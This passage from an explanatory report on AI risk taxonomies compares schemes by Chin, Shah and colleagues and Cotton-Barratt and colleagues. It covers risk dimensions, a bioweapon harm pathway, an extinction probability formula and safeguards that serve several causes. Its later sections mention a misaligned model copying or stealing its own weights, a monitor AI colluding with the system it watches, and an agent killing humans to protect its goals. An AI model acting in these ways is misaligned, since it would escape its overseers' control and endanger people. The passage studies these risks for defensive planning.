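| Polarity | Does it involve one agent or several? | For several, map how they interact |
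| Linearity | Does the harm follow a direct chain, or arise from feedback and interactions? | Use ordinary risk management for a chain, and methods for complex systems otherwise |
| Reach | Does the harm spread beyond those involved? | If so, assess the effects on outsiders |
| Order | Is it a direct effect, or a consequence of an earlier effect? | For later effects, evaluate AI in real use |

The six risks have the following profiles. "Variable" means that the dimension can take different values or does not matter much for that risk.

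| Risk | Intent | Competency | Entity | Polarity | Linearity | Reach | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Intentional | Competent | Humans | One agent | Linear | Internal | First |
| Cyber offence | Intentional | Competent | Variable | One agent | Linear | Internal | First |
| Sudden loss of control | Variable | Competent | AI | One agent | Linear | Internal | First |
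| Gradual loss of control | Unintentional | Competent or variable | Variable | Several agents | Non-linear | Internal | First or variable |
| Environmental risk | Unintentional | Variable | Variable | Variable | Linear | External | First |
| Geopolitical risk | Unintentional | Variable | Variable | Variable | Non-linear | External | Second |

The two double entries for gradual loss of control reflect a disagreement between Chin's detailed discussion and his summary.

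For weapons, the extra dimensions add little. Polarity, reach and order lead to no countermeasures of their own, linearity leads to ordinary risk management, and competency and entity lead to capability tests. Only intent leads to measures aimed specifically at attackers, and any scheme with a category for misuse already covers intent. The dimensions are more useful for gradual loss of control, where an analyst who notices several agents and a non-linear process has reason to study how systems interact instead of inspecting one model.

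Some ratings are also debatable. Chin rates the pandemic's reach as "internal", meaning that the harm mostly stays with people directly involved in the activity, but a pandemic would kill millions of people who had nothing to do with the attack. If its reach were rated external, the countermeasures would also include assessments of the effects on outsiders. Severity is not one of the seven dimensions, and Chin assigns no severities or probabilities, so an analyst can use his scheme to choose a kind of safeguard but not to decide how much to spend on it.

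### Following a biological weapon from hazard to harm

Weapons and cyber offence have almost identical profiles, but a hospital preparing for an epidemic needs different things from one preparing for a computer attack. Chin handles such differences by tracing a pathway for each risk. In his biological case, the hazard is a biological design tool, an AI program that can help design biological agents. The event is the release of an agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death.

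Chin suggests reducing the tool's capabilities at the start of the pathway and making a pandemic less likely or less severe further along. The table lists measures for the steps in between, drawn from Shah and colleagues and from ordinary biosecurity.

| Step | Part of the pathway | Where a safeguard could act |
|---|---|---|
| A developer builds and releases the tool | Hazard | Limit its dangerous capabilities |
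| An attacker gets access to it | Between hazard and event | Vet users and protect the weights |
| The attacker designs an agent | Between hazard and event | Detect and block suspicious requests |
| The attacker produces the agent | Between hazard and event | Have suppliers and laboratories check orders |
| The attacker releases it | Event | Intercept the attack |
| People fall ill and infect others | Consequence | Detect the outbreak, isolate cases and treat patients |

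The cause matters most in the middle of this table. Vetting users makes sense only if somebody might abuse the tool, but doctors would treat a disease in much the same way whether someone released it deliberately or it escaped from a laboratory by accident.

Chin compares the case with the anthrax attacks of 2001, which killed five people and infected 17 others in the United States. Investigators concluded that the perpetrator had sophisticated equipment and knew how to grow, dry and store very pure spores. AI might replace some of that knowledge, but an attacker would still need equipment, so controls on laboratories could remain useful even if every safeguard on the model failed. When Chin was writing in 2025, researchers still disagreed about how much language models alone helped with such weapons.

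He places safeguards at very different points on his pathways for loss of control. For a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, he puts most of the effort at the start, for example by halting development as models approach dangerous levels of automated AI research. For gradual loss of control, the hazard is useful, general-purpose AI, which most people want, so he puts most of the effort later, into managing how society adopts AI and making sure people can still meet their basic needs. Both processes could end in an existential catastrophe, so severity alone cannot determine where on a pathway a safeguard should act.

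### How does a harm grow?

Imagine two attacks that would each kill 10,000 people if nobody responded. In one, terrorists poison a city's water, and most of the victims drink it before anyone falls ill. In the other, they release a contagious disease that takes months to spread. Both attacks are misuse and they are equally severe, but a fast medical response would save few people from the poison and could save nearly everyone from the disease.

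*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) includes this difference in its classification. It divides a process that ends in human extinction into three phases, each with its own layer of defence.

| Phase | Question | Main classes | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | How does the damage start? | Natural events; unforeseen harm, accidents or malice by a few people; unnoticed harm, failures to cooperate or conflict among many | Prevention |
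| Scaling | How does it become a global catastrophe? | Large from the start; leverage, where one step multiplies the damage; cascading, where many smaller steps do | Response |
| Endgame | How does it reach everyone? | It is everywhere, people carry it, or someone hunts the survivors; or survivors lose their habitat or a vital ability | Resilience |

Origin corresponds roughly to cause, and the endgame to the most extreme severity. Scaling is an additional element. Some accounts of severity include speed, as the EU's Code does, but Grey and Segerie's three levels do not.

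An engineered pandemic cascades, so the timing of the response matters a great deal. If an outbreak starts with 100 cases and doubles every three days, there are 3,200 cases after 15 days and 102,400 after 30. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend detecting the damage early and keeping a response ready that the disaster can't disable. For example, a plan for a power cut should not exist only on a computer. When harm scales through leverage instead, there are few chances to intervene, but blocking a single step can prevent most of the harm.

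One of their examples is an AI agent that unexpectedly learns very fast and kills humans to stop them from interfering with its goals. This case differs from the pandemic in its late stages as well. An isolated community might escape a disease that travellers carry, but an agent trying to leave no survivors could anticipate where people would hide. Whether the process causing the harm has a purpose therefore still matters long after the harm has begun.

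The probability that a given risk causes extinction is

p = c × g × e,

where c is the chance that it causes a catastrophe, g the chance that the catastrophe then becomes global, and e the chance that a global catastrophe then kills everyone. If c is 10%, g is 20% and e is 1%, p is one in 5,000. Halving any of the three makes it one in 10,000. Cutting c by five percentage points halves p, but cutting g by five points reduces it by only a quarter. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise comparing how often the same money could halve each probability. For a large asteroid, g is close to 100% whatever people do, so the money should go to deflecting asteroids and securing food. For most other risks, the cheapest improvements in each layer run out, and a large budget does best when it covers all three.

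Grey and Segerie advise that existential risks require prevention instead of reaction. This advice needs qualifying, because a process that would otherwise end in extinction may begin as an outbreak that people can contain. They have to prepare the response in advance, but they don't have to start it before the first person falls ill.

The formula counts only extinction, so it leaves out a permanent dictatorship and understates the value of prevention, which would also avert smaller disasters. The layers can also interfere with one another. For example, travel restrictions during a pandemic might slow research on a treatment.

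### Safeguards that serve several causes

Sorting safeguards by cause can make those that work against more than one cause look less valuable than they are. For example, protecting a model's weights can stop a criminal from stealing the model and a misaligned model from copying itself elsewhere. Suppose a company expects 0.02 catastrophic events a year from misuse and 0.02 from misalignment, and three safeguards cost the same.

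| Safeguard | Reduction in misuse events | Reduction in misalignment events | Total reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks on users (halve misuse) | 0.010 | 0 | 0.010 |
| Better oversight in training (halves misalignment) | 0 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Stronger weight security (cuts both by 40%) | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.016 |

A misuse team with money for one safeguard would choose the checks on users, and a misalignment team would choose better oversight. Together they would prevent 0.020 of the 0.040 events a year. If they pooled their money, they could buy weight security and one of the others, which would prevent 0.022 events a year, assuming that each safeguard works as well in combination as it does alone. Neither team would have found this combination by considering only its own cause.

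The same measure can still need a different design for each cause. Shah and colleagues use monitoring against both misuse and misalignment. A monitor for misuse looks for users trying to access dangerous capabilities. A monitor for misalignment may itself be an AI system, so its designers have to consider whether it would cooperate with the system it watches instead of reporting it. Access controls against misuse limit which people can use a model, while those against misalignment limit which tools and data the model can use. A company can use the same budget and engineers for both causes, but it still needs to consider the cause when deciding what to build.

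Cases that combine misuse and misalignment are harder. Shah and colleagues give the example of a misaligned system that gets a criminal's help to steal its own weights. The people who vet customers might see a customer with no record of abuse, while the people who oversee the model might see only a conversation. If each team looks only for its own kind of threat, either could reasonably assume that the other is dealing with the case. Shah and colleagues would apply the safeguards for both misuse and misalignment, and they leave measures designed for such combinations to future work.

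The deadliest accident in aviation history, which Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe, crossed such a boundary. Two aircraft collided on the runway of an airport to which flights had been diverted after a terrorist attack at another airport. The resulting congestion prevented controllers from keeping taxiing aircraft away from those taking off. A safety team that studied accidents separately from attacks might not have considered that an attack elsewhere could remove one of its safeguards.

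### Starting from a capability or a sector

Someone deciding whether to release a model may do better to start with its capabilities. If the model could not cause severe harm even if it tried, Shah and colleagues can use that fact to argue that it is safe from either misuse or misalignment. The analyst needs to separate the two causes only once the model is too capable for this argument to hold. Shah and colleagues expect this argument may soon stop working for misalignment.

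People who run hospitals or power grids may prefer to start with what could fail. A hospital needs backup electricity whether a criminal, a misaligned agent or a faulty forecast causes the power cut. Its managers can decide how much fuel to store by asking how long a cut might last and which patients depend on machines. The cause matters later, when someone has to decide whether to call the police, withdraw an AI system or repair a transformer. It also affects how long a cut might last, since an attacker could attack again after the first repair.

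### Does a taxonomy improve anyone's decisions?

The case for all these schemes rests on argument and example. Shah and colleagues, Chin, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues do not measure whether analysts who use their schemes find more risks or choose better safeguards than analysts who do not. Chin writes that his approach supports systematic risk identification, but he does not compare it with another method. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues say only that they hope their classification will help inform later decisions, and Grey and Segerie say they divided risks by cause for explanatory purposes.

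Researchers could test this directly at fairly low cost. They could describe the plan for a past AI test, such as one of the Claude evaluations that later reached real companies, to 60 safety engineers who didn't know how it had turned out. A third of the engineers would get a taxonomy of causes, a third a list of capabilities and a third a blank page. Judges who didn't know which group each engineer was in would count how many asked whether the machines were really offline and how many proposed a safeguard that would have worked. A result from one case would be little evidence about catastrophes that have never happened, so the researchers would need to repeat the exercise with many cases. They should also check whether the taxonomy does harm, because an analyst who has put one risk in every category may stop looking too soon.
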